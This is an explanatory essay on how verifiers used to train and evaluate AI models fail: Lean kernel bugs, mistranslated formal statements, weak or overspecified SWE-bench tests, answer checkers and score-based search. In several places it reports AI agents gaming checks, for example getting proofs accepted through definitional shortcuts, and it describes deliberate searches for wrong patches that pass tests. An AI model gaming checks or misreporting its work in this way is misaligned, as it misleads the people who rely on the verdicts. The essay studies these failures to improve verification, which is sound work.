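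The Collatz bug got past comparator because the kernel mishandled the exported proof. A second kernel could have stopped it, but only if the user had switched one on and kept it up to date. The sample configuration for comparator shown on Reservoir has nanoda, one such kernel, switched off.

A second kernel is most useful when somebody wrote it without copying the first. According to Lean's June 2026 presentation, disagreements between such kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. In February, Breitner (2026) listed five checkers in the public collection and considered three of them complete and serious. Some version of each of the three could pass all the tests, but the three didn't all pass at the same time. The collection has grown since, but several kernels that copy the same code may add little more than one would.

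### How much belongs in a kernel

Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He said he wasn't gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and might have another tomorrow. His complaint is that the design of proof assistants that store proof terms, such as Lean and Rocq, seems to require a lot of machinery in the kernel. Their kernels contain rules for recursive functions and user-defined data types, and they also evaluate programs.

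HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, has a kernel of about 500 lines. Users can define recursive functions and complicated data types, but the code for this is outside the kernel and must derive each step from a few basic rules. A mistake in that code leads to an error message or an unfinished proof, whereas a mistake in the corresponding code in Lean can lead to a proof of False.

The Collatz bug supports Paulson, because it was in the handling of nested data types, which HOL Light leaves out of its kernel. But Lean's extra machinery lets the kernel evaluate a program without a separate logical step for every step of the calculation, and lets proof terms contain programs that people want to run. Outside checkers can also use Lean's stored proof terms, whereas an LCF-style system needn't keep a proof once it has the theorem, and must record it specially for outsiders to check.

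De Moura defends the design by arguing that the bug was an error in the implementation and left Lean's logic intact. He also argues that independent checking still works if users run current versions, because it took two distinct bugs to defeat it. He gave a similar answer in Superinteressante's interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* when asked why people distrusted OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. He said that members of the community had run the proof through checkers they built themselves, and that it passed.

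Paulson's proposal makes bugs less likely, while de Moura's makes it more likely that someone will notice them. The two are compatible, and a developer choosing a checker to train against has reason to want both, since a bug that someone notices a month later will already have shaped the policy.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

Another way to gain confidence in a checker is to prove that it never accepts a false statement. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues did this for HOL Light in *HOL with Definitions* (2014). They proved that the logic is sound, including its rules for introducing definitions, and that a version of the kernel written in the language CakeML follows that logic.

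Lean's larger kernel is harder to prove correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a complete checker written in Lean so that people could prove things about it. The checker could check all of Mathlib and ran 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel. Carneiro had proved parts of it correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug. But those partial proofs didn't prevent lean4lean from inheriting the Collatz bug.

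The soundness proofs of con-leche and con-ron assume set theory. Any proof that Lean's logic is sound has to assume something that Lean can't prove by itself, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have used set theory for a century without finding a contradiction, and most will accept it more readily than thousands of lines of C++.

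A soundness proof describes a checker's algorithm, not the compiled program that the computer runs. The overflow that Selsam reported was in Lean's runtime, which such a proof doesn't normally cover. Running a checker on that runtime therefore means trusting some of the same code, however good the proof is.

The proof may also rest on a wrong description of its subject. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for automated solvers. One part was a formal semantics, a mathematical account of what questions in a program verifier's language mean. It failed four of six independent reviews, although the project's own validator reported full success every time. In the fourth round, the reviewers produced a question that two parts of the system interpreted differently, so the system certified a false result. The agents' own tests had missed this flaw, and the project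 kept the example as a permanent test.

### One wrong symbol in Goldbach's conjecture

The kernel can do its job perfectly and still certify the wrong theorem. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might translate it into Lean like this:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (big : 2 < n) (even : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → n = p + q
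```

The symbol ∃ means "there exist", so the statement is that there exist two numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, they add up to n. It has the right name and hypotheses, but it is trivial. Choosing p = q = 4 satisfies it for every n, because 4 isn't prime and a condition whose "if" part is false counts as true. A correct translation replaces the two arrows after `p.Prime` and `q.Prime` with ∧ ("and"), so that p and q must be prime.

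The kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof, but someone who read the statement quickly could easily think that the machine had settled Goldbach's conjecture.

Other mistakes are just as small. If the translator used ∧ correctly but dropped the hypothesis `2 < n`, the statement would be false, because 2 is even and isn't the sum of two primes. If the translator mistakenly required n to be prime, the theorem would be about even primes greater than 2. There are none, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion about them, including that they are all 17. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.

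Edge cases also arise from Lean's conventions. Every function in Lean has to return a value, so subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, and dividing by zero gives zero. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the examples 2 − 3 = 0 and 2/0 = 0. A translator who writes a − b + b = a for natural numbers has written a false statement, because 2 − 3 + 3 is 3 in Lean, not 2.

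Mistakes that make a statement weaker than intended are harder to notice than mistakes that make it false, because the prover can still find a valid proof. When the statement is false, the prover fails or finds a disproof, which points to the mistake. If a prover quickly solves a problem that people have worked on for decades, it makes sense to reread the statement before reading the proof.

### How often statements are wrong

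*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audited widely used collections of Lean problems with programs that check for common mistakes, such as vacuous hypotheses and unguarded division. The programs flagged 4,833 possible faults across all released versions of the collections, and 399 issues came with a proof of the fault. Neither number is an error rate, because one bad statement can appear in several versions, some flags are false alarms, and the programs can't recognise a well-formed statement that means something other than what was intended. Researchers use these collections to compare provers, so a prover's score may include theorems that are true for the wrong reason.

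Definitions can hide the same problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that in one group of AI agents, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. An agent that may define "prime" for itself can choose a definition that makes the theorem easy while the statement looks unchanged. These agents were trying to get tasks accepted, so the rate may not apply to machine translations in general. Still, a checker's verdict can lose its value when the agent being checked writes part of the specification.

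In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise the theory of machine learning, three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI agent that was writing the library. One of them bounded the area under a curve from above by the area of a rectangle. This works if the curve only rises or only falls and the rectangle is as tall as the curve's higher end, but this curve could both rise and fall. The agent kept leaving `sorry` placeholders in the proofs and proposing bigger and bigger rewrites. A person eventually constructed counterexamples that showed the statements themselves were wrong.

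Mathematicians can also disagree about a statement after they have all read it. Superinteressante reports a debate over whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof answers the original question. Checking the proof with another kernel could not settle this debate.

### Verified software

In verified software, the theorem describes how a program behaves. Here too, the theorem may not match what the developers intended, so a program can have bugs even though its proof is valid.

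Lean's June presentation gives an example from a verified version of zlib, a standard data compression library. The theorem establishes that compressing any data up to a given size, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data. No amount of testing could establish this for every such input.

But the theorem covers only files that the library's own compressor produced. It doesn't specify what the decompressor will do with a damaged file or one that an attacker wrote. It also doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is any smaller, since two functions that copied their input unchanged would satisfy it.

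In 2026, someone searched the verified software for bugs and found two, both outside what the proofs covered. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker's input makes a program stop responding or crash. Nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. It was in Lean's C++ runtime, which the proofs assumed was correct. The search found no bugs in the code that the proofs covered.

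This is good evidence for verification, though it is only one case. The properties that had been proved held, and the bugs were outside what the proofs covered. Companies hoping to verify software on a large scale will run into the same limit. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone first has to specify how an application should behave, and designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it. Mathematicians have usually agreed on what a theorem says before anyone tries to prove it, but a company that wants its application verified often hasn't worked out in such detail what the application should do.

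### Auditing the statement

A statement is safest when many people have already examined it for other purposes, as with the Mathlib definition behind the Riemann Hypothesis proof. New research rarely has that advantage because it introduces new definitions.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes the audit of a large formalisation in quantum complexity theory, which used five checks and a separate mathematical review. One program compared each theorem's hypotheses with its conclusion, because an agent that can't prove a claim may quietly assume it. Another looked for words that suggested unfinished work in the theorems that corresponded to results in the papers. A third made compilation fail if a theorem used an unexpected axiom. A fourth matched the formal definitions to the project's written plan. The researchers added several of these checks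 during the project, after problems appeared. In April, for instance, they found that the proof of one important part was missing.

Each of these fixed rules finds only the kind of mistake its author anticipated. Deciding whether a formal statement means the same as a sentence in a paper requires understanding both. People can do this, but slowly, so developers with millions of statements to check turn to language models.

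The training prior can then influence the verdict again. A model that reads the faulty Goldbach statement has seen the conjecture many times, and everything except two arrows is familiar. If the same model or a similar one wrote the translation, it may also judge its own mistake plausible. The reviews in *AI4SLT* failed even though the agent had several chances.

Even after a fairly good audit of the translations, many accepted proofs may be worthless if the real problems are hard. Suppose a developer has 1,000 open problems and a translator mistakenly turns 50 of them into trivial statements. A model audits the translations and catches 40 of these. The prover then solves all 10 of the remaining trivial statements and 1 percent of the 950 correct ones, which is 9 or 10. About half of the accepted proofs are then worthless, although the kernel made no errors and only about 1 percent of the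 statements that passed the audit were wrong. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general, and it gets worse with harder problems because the prover solves fewer of the real ones. If the developer trains on the accepted proofs, about half of the rewards will come from mistranslations.

A model can help find faults without its judgment being final if it has to produce evidence that the kernel can check. For example, it might write a proof that a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other. The 399 proven issues are of this kind, and nobody has to trust the program or model that suggested them. A translator can also supply an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, which shows that the theorem is not vacuous. The search for faults is still a one-sided check, because the model's prior affects which faults it looks for.

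*AI4SLT* recommends that a person review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it. It also recommends looking for counterexamples to any inequality that isn't obvious, and rereading the statement when an agent keeps failing to prove it. When there are too many statements to review this way, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* suggests rechecking a random sample of the comparisons that people and agents have made between formal and informal statements. This gives separate error rates for people and agents, so a developer can tell whether the agents are already more accurate. The base-rate example is a reason to draw a separate sample from the statements the prover proved, because the trivial ones are concentrated there.

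## Running the program: tests as evidence of merit

Few programs come with a proof that they are correct, so developers who train a coding model usually run its programs and look at what comes out. MBPP, a public set of small Python exercises, asks for a function that finds the nth term of an arithmetic progression, a list of numbers that goes up by the same amount each time. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give the reference solution:

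```
def tn_ap(a, n, d):
    tn = a + (n - 1) * d
    return tn
```

The first term is a and the step is d. Starting at 1 and going up by 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, so `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)` should return 9. A test consists of an input and its expected output.

To turn tests into a reward, the training system copies the policy's program into a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. It runs the program on each test input and compares the output with the expected one. The reward is typically 1 if every test passes and 0 if any output is wrong or the program crashes or exceeds a time limit. The system needs the time limit because some programs never finish, but the limit also causes correct programs to fail if they are too slow.

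The results of these tests don't depend on how the function works. A function that starts at a and adds d in a loop n − 1 times also returns 9, even though few programmers would write it that way.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, applies the same method to real software. As Aggarwal and Hu (2026) describe it in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, a model receives a project's code and a report of a problem in it, then writes a patch (a change to the code). The patch counts as solving the task if it passes two sets of hidden tests. The evaluation tests fail on the original code and should pass on the patched code. The regression tests pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards, as evidence that the patch broke nothing else.

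### The test oracle problem

Somebody has to know the right output before a test can check for it. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if nobody has a practical way to tell whether its output is right. A common reason is that people wrote the program to find an answer they didn't already have.

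Barr and colleagues sort test oracles by the source of the answer. A specified oracle compares the program's behaviour with a formal description. A derived oracle uses something else the developers have, such as an earlier version of the program. An implicit oracle detects faults that are obvious without a description, such as crashes. If none of these is adequate, a person has to judge. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012, of which only 56 dealt with the lack of an automatic oracle.

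In most coding exercises, the expected outputs come from a reference solution, which can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. On SWE-bench, the programmers who originally fixed each problem wrote the tests to confirm their own fix.

### What a pass shows

A failed test shows that a program is wrong, provided the expected output is right, but a pass shows only that the program works on that input. Bottman and Oblomkov changed one constant in the progression function, so that it computes a + (n − 2) · d. The altered function returns 7 instead of 9 for `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)`, but both versions return 4 for `tn_ap(4, 3, 0)` because the step is zero. The second test misses the bug even though it has 100 percent line coverage, meaning that it runs every line of the function.

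Suppose a bug shows up on 1 percent of inputs and a developer tests 100 inputs at random. The chance that all 100 miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Getting this below 5 percent takes 299 tests. If the bug shows up on one input in a million, 100 random tests will miss it 99.99 percent of the time. Experienced testers therefore choose inputs where programs tend to go wrong, such as zero, an empty list or the largest allowed value.

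A developer who tries many programs and keeps whichever passes is more likely to accept a wrong one. About 690 random tests reduce the chance of missing a bug that affects 1 percent of inputs to 0.1 percent. If each of 1,000 distinct wrong programs has that chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 10,000 wrong programs, it is nearly certain. More tests can offset this with fairly little extra work if the bug is common. About 1,150 random tests per program would reduce the 63 percent to 1 percent. For a bug that affects one in a million inputs, the same protection would take more than 11 million tests per program.

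These figures assume that each wrong program gets its own random tests. In practice, every program runs against the same fixed suite, and programs written by similar models tend to make similar mistakes. If the suite doesn't catch a mistake, every program that makes it can pass.

### Suites that pass wrong programs

The 2023 project EvalPlus gave an early measure of how much ordinary test suites miss. It expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, which lowered models' scores by up to 19 to 29 percent, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. The survey also cites a study of MBPP in which people inspected programs that had passed the original tests but failed an extended set. Only about half of those programs were wrong, so some of the added tests were at fault.

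Researchers have found the same weakness in SWE-bench. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies. In the first, 12.75 percent of 251 patches by an early agent were wrong but passed the tests. The second used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for OpenAI, and found that 7.8 percent of the passing patches from three systems were wrong.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write stricter tests for all 500 tasks. They reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading systems. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 percent, and the top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

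One task, in the website framework Django, required a patch to give a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that did not convert other kinds of password to text, and all 25 passed until a new test used a number as the password. Independent errors would hardly ever produce so many patches with the same flaw.

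Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct, because a stricter test can also reject a good patch. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks checked for peculiarities of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before the final count. They describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Nobody has measured the second figure. Excluding those 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, about 15 percent of the total, so the conclusion that the original tests are weak doesn't depend on the corrections.

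A deliberate search finds more gaps in the tests. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which an attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed. It found one for 18.4 percent of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5 percent with repeated attempts.

### Suites that reject correct programs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports errors in the opposite direction. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4 percent of these tasks.

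In 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool use Python's type hints. The original fix included a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. That name isn't in the task description, so a working fix that gives the function a different name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One such description covers only a missing root in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three separate problems.

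The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, so even if the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose had no faults, about 16 percent of the benchmark's tasks would be faulty.

OpenAI had recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human decision found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. Both reviewed only the 286 tasks that a first filter had flagged, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed. The estimate covers tasks that can accept wrong solutions as well as tasks that can reject correct ones. The engineers chose tests that check too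 little as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By then the best models were passing 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent had been impossible, they could have passed at most 70 percent, so at least a tenth of the tasks must have been both broken and passed. Weak tests probably account for some of these passes. In others, a model must have supplied a detail that the description left out.

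### How resemblance gets back in

A model can supply a missing detail by making the conventional choice. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks whose tests require an arbitrary detail, such as an exact error message or the order of a list, although human reviewers had considered the tests fair. Nearly all the leading systems passed these tests, presumably because they chose the required detail.

A model can also remember a detail that the task description leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. While working on that task, the model recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then probed three models from different companies and found that each could reproduce details of some tasks or their original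 fixes from memory.

In both cases, the training prior helps a model pass. If two fixes are equally good but only one uses the expected name, the tests pass only the one that resembles the original. This violates the typicality condition even without a learned judge. A developer who trains on such tests rewards the policy for guessing what the original programmer wrote.

Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure how common it is for tests to reject correct fixes. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, but not the original fix, and had them look for a reasonable correct fix that would fail the tests. If both models found one, the task was flagged as overspecified. On tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89 percent of the overspecified ones and 4 percent of the fair ones. It flagged 23 percent of all tasks in SWE-bench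 Verified and 35 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

On average, 31 percent of the 30 leading systems solved a flagged Verified task, compared with 88 percent for an unflagged one. Flagged tasks could just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu looked for correct patches among the failures. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests wherever it judged that they required more than the task description did. The researchers then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the evaluation tests, and 61 percent passed the loosened versions.

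Loosening tests lets more patches pass whether or not the original tests were unfair. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks. A sample of patches from four of those tasks fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened tests had accepted incorrect patches. The 61 percent is therefore an upper bound on the share of failed patches that were correct.

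A fairer comparison used the same instructions for both groups of tasks, allowed the model to leave tests unchanged, and didn't tell it what the judges had found. On the flagged tasks, 49 percent of failed patches passed after the model loosened the tests. On the others, it left every test unchanged. But the model was also one of the two judges, so this result partly repeats its earlier judgments. OpenAI's human reviews firmly establish the direction of the error, but its size is still uncertain.

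### Tests without a list of answers

Property-based testing is one of several ways to learn more from running a program than a short list of examples can show. Testers state a property that every correct output must have, and a tool checks it on many random inputs. For example, the first term of a progression is a, so `tn_ap(a, 1, d)` must return a. The altered function, with n − 2, returns a − d, so it fails as soon as the tool tries a nonzero d. The property must be demanding as well as true, because a function that always returns a would pass this test.

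Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, compares the outputs of two or more runs. Moving one place along the progression must add d, so `tn_ap(a, n + 1, d)` minus `tn_ap(a, n, d)` must equal d. The tester doesn't need to know either output in advance. This check catches the function that always returns a, but it misses the altered function, because shifting every term by one place keeps the steps the same. A function that passes both checks can be wrong only on inputs that nobody tried, because a first term and a constant step define the progression completely, though few real programs have such a short complete description.

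Another way is to run two implementations on the same input and see whether they differ. Bottman and Oblomkov did this with the reference and altered functions. They accepted an input as proof of a bug if the reference ran normally on it and the altered function returned something different, crashed or timed out. This requires a second implementation, which a developer may not have for a problem that nobody has solved. The two programs also need different faults. If two similar models wrote them, both may have misread the description in the same way.

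A difference between two programs' outputs isn't always a bug, either. Suppose a progression starts at 0 and goes up by 0.1. The reference solution gives the eleventh term as 1.0, but the function that adds the step in a loop gives 0.9999999999999999 because Python rounds at each addition. An exact comparison would reject the loop, although both functions are correct for any practical purpose. A small tolerance solves this, as long as it isn't large enough to accept the kind of off-by-one answer that Xin found.

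### Testing the tests

A developer can plant bugs in a program to estimate how much its test suite would miss. Each altered program, such as the progression function with n − 2, is called a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite catches. The test with a step of zero covers every line but would miss the n − 2 mutant.

The score is informative only if the mutants resemble mistakes that programmers or models make. Someone also has to remove mutants that behave exactly like the original. Writing d · (n − 1) instead of (n − 1) · d changes the function's text but not its result, so no fair test could catch it.

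Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write subtly wrong patches (mutants) that passed the existing tests, and used a majority vote of three language-model judgments to decide whether each one was relevant and really different from the reference. In their results, coverage alone added little. A first set of new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had yet run raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at the mutants raised it to 251.

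Language models can write tests far faster than people can, but the models also need a source for the expected outputs. If a model works them out from the description, any misreading gets built into the tests. If it gets them by running the reference solution, the tests can pick up that solution's arbitrary choices, as happened in the 53 tasks. Yu and colleagues had the model look for such tests and make them more general, but their inspection still found those 53 tasks.

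Running the new tests catches some of these mistakes. Aggarwal and Hu kept a loosened suite only if the original code still failed it and the reference patch and the patches that had passed before still passed. None of these checks limits how loose the tests can get. In one task, the loosened test accepted any absolute path that named the program pylint, so a patch that returned the wrong path `/tmp/pylint` would pass.

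A developer with limited time can begin with the worst test suites. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that used 16 sample programs per exercise to predict which suites would pass wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst removed about half of the expected false passes.

### Matching a final answer

Most mathematics exercises used in training have one known answer, so the checker only has to compare the policy's final answer with an answer key. The simplest checkers compare the text, so they reject 0.5 when the key has 1/2. A symbolic checker can accept 0.5 because it parses both answers as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal, for instance by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. This works only if the checker can parse the notation.

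The correct answers that rule-based checkers reject are therefore mainly those in unexpected notation. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that such checkers had rejected, of which 38.5 percent were correct. Most of the correct answers differed from the key in language, formatting or notation. Checkers can also fail to extract the answer correctly from the output. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, changing only the extraction method can shift a model's score by up to 10 points.

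Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that rule-based checkers work for a surprisingly narrow range of questions, even in subjects with well-defined answers. They replaced the rules with a language model given the answer key. They report that strong models' judgments closely match people's when the models have a correct answer to compare with. A plausible but wrong answer is less likely to pass this comparison than a judgment made from scratch, but it still can.

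One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey compared a rule-based checker with a language model on MATH-500, a set of 500 of these problems.

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |

The language model did worse on both counts here. Other models may do better, but this result is a reason not to replace a strict checker just because it rejects some good answers. TinyV, which the survey also covers, keeps the rules and uses a small language model only to recheck the answers they reject. The small model can recover correct answers, but it can also accept wrong ones, and no one has published its false positive rate.

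Even a checker that compares answers perfectly can reward a lucky guess. Suppose a policy knows the answers to 20 percent of a set of multiple-choice questions with four options, and guesses the rest at random. It gets 40 percent right, and half of its rewards are for guesses. If the answers were instead whole numbers from 0 to 999, fewer than 1 in 200 of its rewards would be for guesses.

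## Scores, experiments and resolved forecasts

Many problems have no answer key because nobody knows the best answer. The shortest route through a million towns is usually unknown, but a program can easily calculate the length of any proposed route and compare it with the length of another. An oracle of this kind returns a number instead of a pass or a fail. The number can come from a calculation, an experiment or an event that the developer has to wait for.

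### Searching for a higher score

One way to use a score is to have a model write many programs, keep the highest-scoring ones, and ask the model to improve on them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) did this with Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of their problems was to find large cap sets. In a space where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines wrap around at the edges, a cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line. In two dimensions the largest cap sets have four points, such as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). In eight dimensions the space has 6,561 points, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be.

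The user gives FunSearch an evaluator and a simple starting program. For cap sets, most of the program is fixed and adds points one at a time, always taking the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities. In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. The model writes a new version, and the evaluator runs the program with it. If the program crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set, FunSearch discards the new version. Otherwise, FunSearch scores the version by the number of points in the set and adds it to the database used for later prompts.

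FunSearch divides its database into several separate populations so that variants of one early success don't take over the whole database. Periodically, it empties the worst half of the populations and restarts each with a copy of a good program from one of the surviving populations.

FunSearch used about a million samples from the model to find a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496. Each pair of points lies on exactly one line, which contains one other point, so anyone can check the result by having a computer confirm, for all 130,816 pairs, that the third point isn't in the set. This proves that a cap set of this size exists, but not that it is the largest possible.

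The model's parameters never changed, so its training prior still determined which programs it was likely to write. But the programs in the prompt changed, which can make unusual programs more likely. Suppose a good program needs five unusual changes, and the model makes each with probability 1 in 100. It would make all five together in only 1 of 10 billion attempts. If each change raises the score by itself, finding them one after another takes about 500 attempts. A pass/fail test that only the finished program could pass would not reward the first four changes.

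DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, runs the same loop on a larger scale (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). It takes a program from the database, adds others as inspiration, and prompts a language model for specific changes to the code. It then applies the changes, runs the evaluator and stores the result. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed an evaluation that took at most 20 minutes. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of hundreds of lines, using evaluations that can take hours on many machines, and it needs thousands of samples rather than the millions FunSearch used.

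AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The standard method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes 7, and applying it twice to a 4 × 4 matrix takes 7 × 7, or 49. Novikov and colleagues call the new method the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting in 56 years. They also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent.

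### Who decides what to score

In mathematics, the definition of the problem usually provides the score, but in other fields someone has to devise one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't stated and finding scores that led to valid solutions. If a score for delivery routes leaves out drivers' working hours, for example, it will favour routes that no driver could complete.

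AlphaEvolve also lets users add grades from a language model for qualities that are hard to measure with a program, such as the simplicity of the code. That part of the score then reflects any bias the model has toward familiar code.

In later work, the model does more of the search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a construction. The evaluator gives each program a fixed amount of time and scores the best construction it finds. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source version of the method to look for matrices with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern. In these systems, people design the loop that decides which programs to build on. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets an AI agent make that decision, and the agent writes its own tools and runs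 experiments before it submits a candidate. The agent's habits can influence where the search goes, but a separate verifier still computes the score.

### Training on scores without solutions

Developers can also use scores to train a model. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called RiVER in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*. They trained two small open models on 12 tasks from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, where entrants write programs that look for good solutions to problems too hard to solve exactly. For each task, the model writes 16 programs, which all run on the same 10 hidden test cases. The contest's evaluator rejects invalid outputs and scores the rest. Nobody supplies a reference program or the best possible score.

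The average of the raw scores makes a poor reward because some test cases produce much larger numbers than others. If program A beats program B by 10 points on nine cases, and B beats A by 1,000 points on a tenth, larger case, B has the higher average. RiVER instead ranks the 16 programs on each case separately. The best program gets 1, an invalid output gets −1, and the others get between 0.5 and −0.5 according to rank. A program's reward is its average over the 10 cases.

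Typical programs have another advantage in training, even though the evaluator doesn't favour them. If the policy writes a common method ten times and a better, unusual one once, the update includes ten small pushes toward the common method and one large push toward the better one. Lin and colleagues reduce this problem but don't eliminate it by setting the winner's reward well above the others. If the ten common programs tie for second place on a test case, each gets 0.15, for a total of 1.5 against the winner's 1. With rewards spaced evenly from 1 to −1, their total would be 2.7.

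Lin and colleagues tested the models on ALE-Bench, which rates them on other contests of the same kind, and on three sets of ordinary programming problems with pass/fail tests.

| Model and reward | ALE-Bench rating | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | USACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 845 | 56.1% | 49.2% | 40.4% |
| Raw scores | 903 | 56.7% | 49.3% | 40.2% |
| RiVER | 987 | 58.3% | 51.4% | 43.3% |
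| GLM-Z1-9B, before training | 805 | 49.2% | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Raw scores | 886 | 53.3% | 48.0% | 32.8% |
| RiVER | 962 | 54.7% | 49.7% | 34.3% |

The ratings rose by about 150 points, though even a rating of 987 is lower than about three quarters of human contestants' ratings. The gains on pass/fail problems are smaller but more surprising, since no training task had a known solution. Lin and colleagues conclude that raw scores don't produce this transfer. That is true of Qwen, but GLM got 4.1 of its 5.5 extra points on LiveCodeBench v5 with raw scores, so the evidence for ranking is clearer on the contests than on pass/fail problems.

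A ranking doesn't record how good the winner is, so the best of 16 poor programs gets the same reward as the best of 16 excellent ones. But it gives the policy something to learn from on hard tasks. If a policy passes a test once in 100 attempts, there is an 85 percent chance that all 16 of its samples fail and get the same reward, whereas a score can still separate them.

### Feedback from a laboratory

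Novikov and colleagues left out tasks that need manual experiments, which excludes most of what biologists want to know. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory, tried to close this gap by connecting the laboratory to GPT-5. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

The task was to make protein more cheaply without living cells. A cell-free reaction combines the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA, salts, sugars and other chemicals, and the best proportions are hard to predict. The test protein glows green, so the brightness of a finished reaction indicates how much protein it made.

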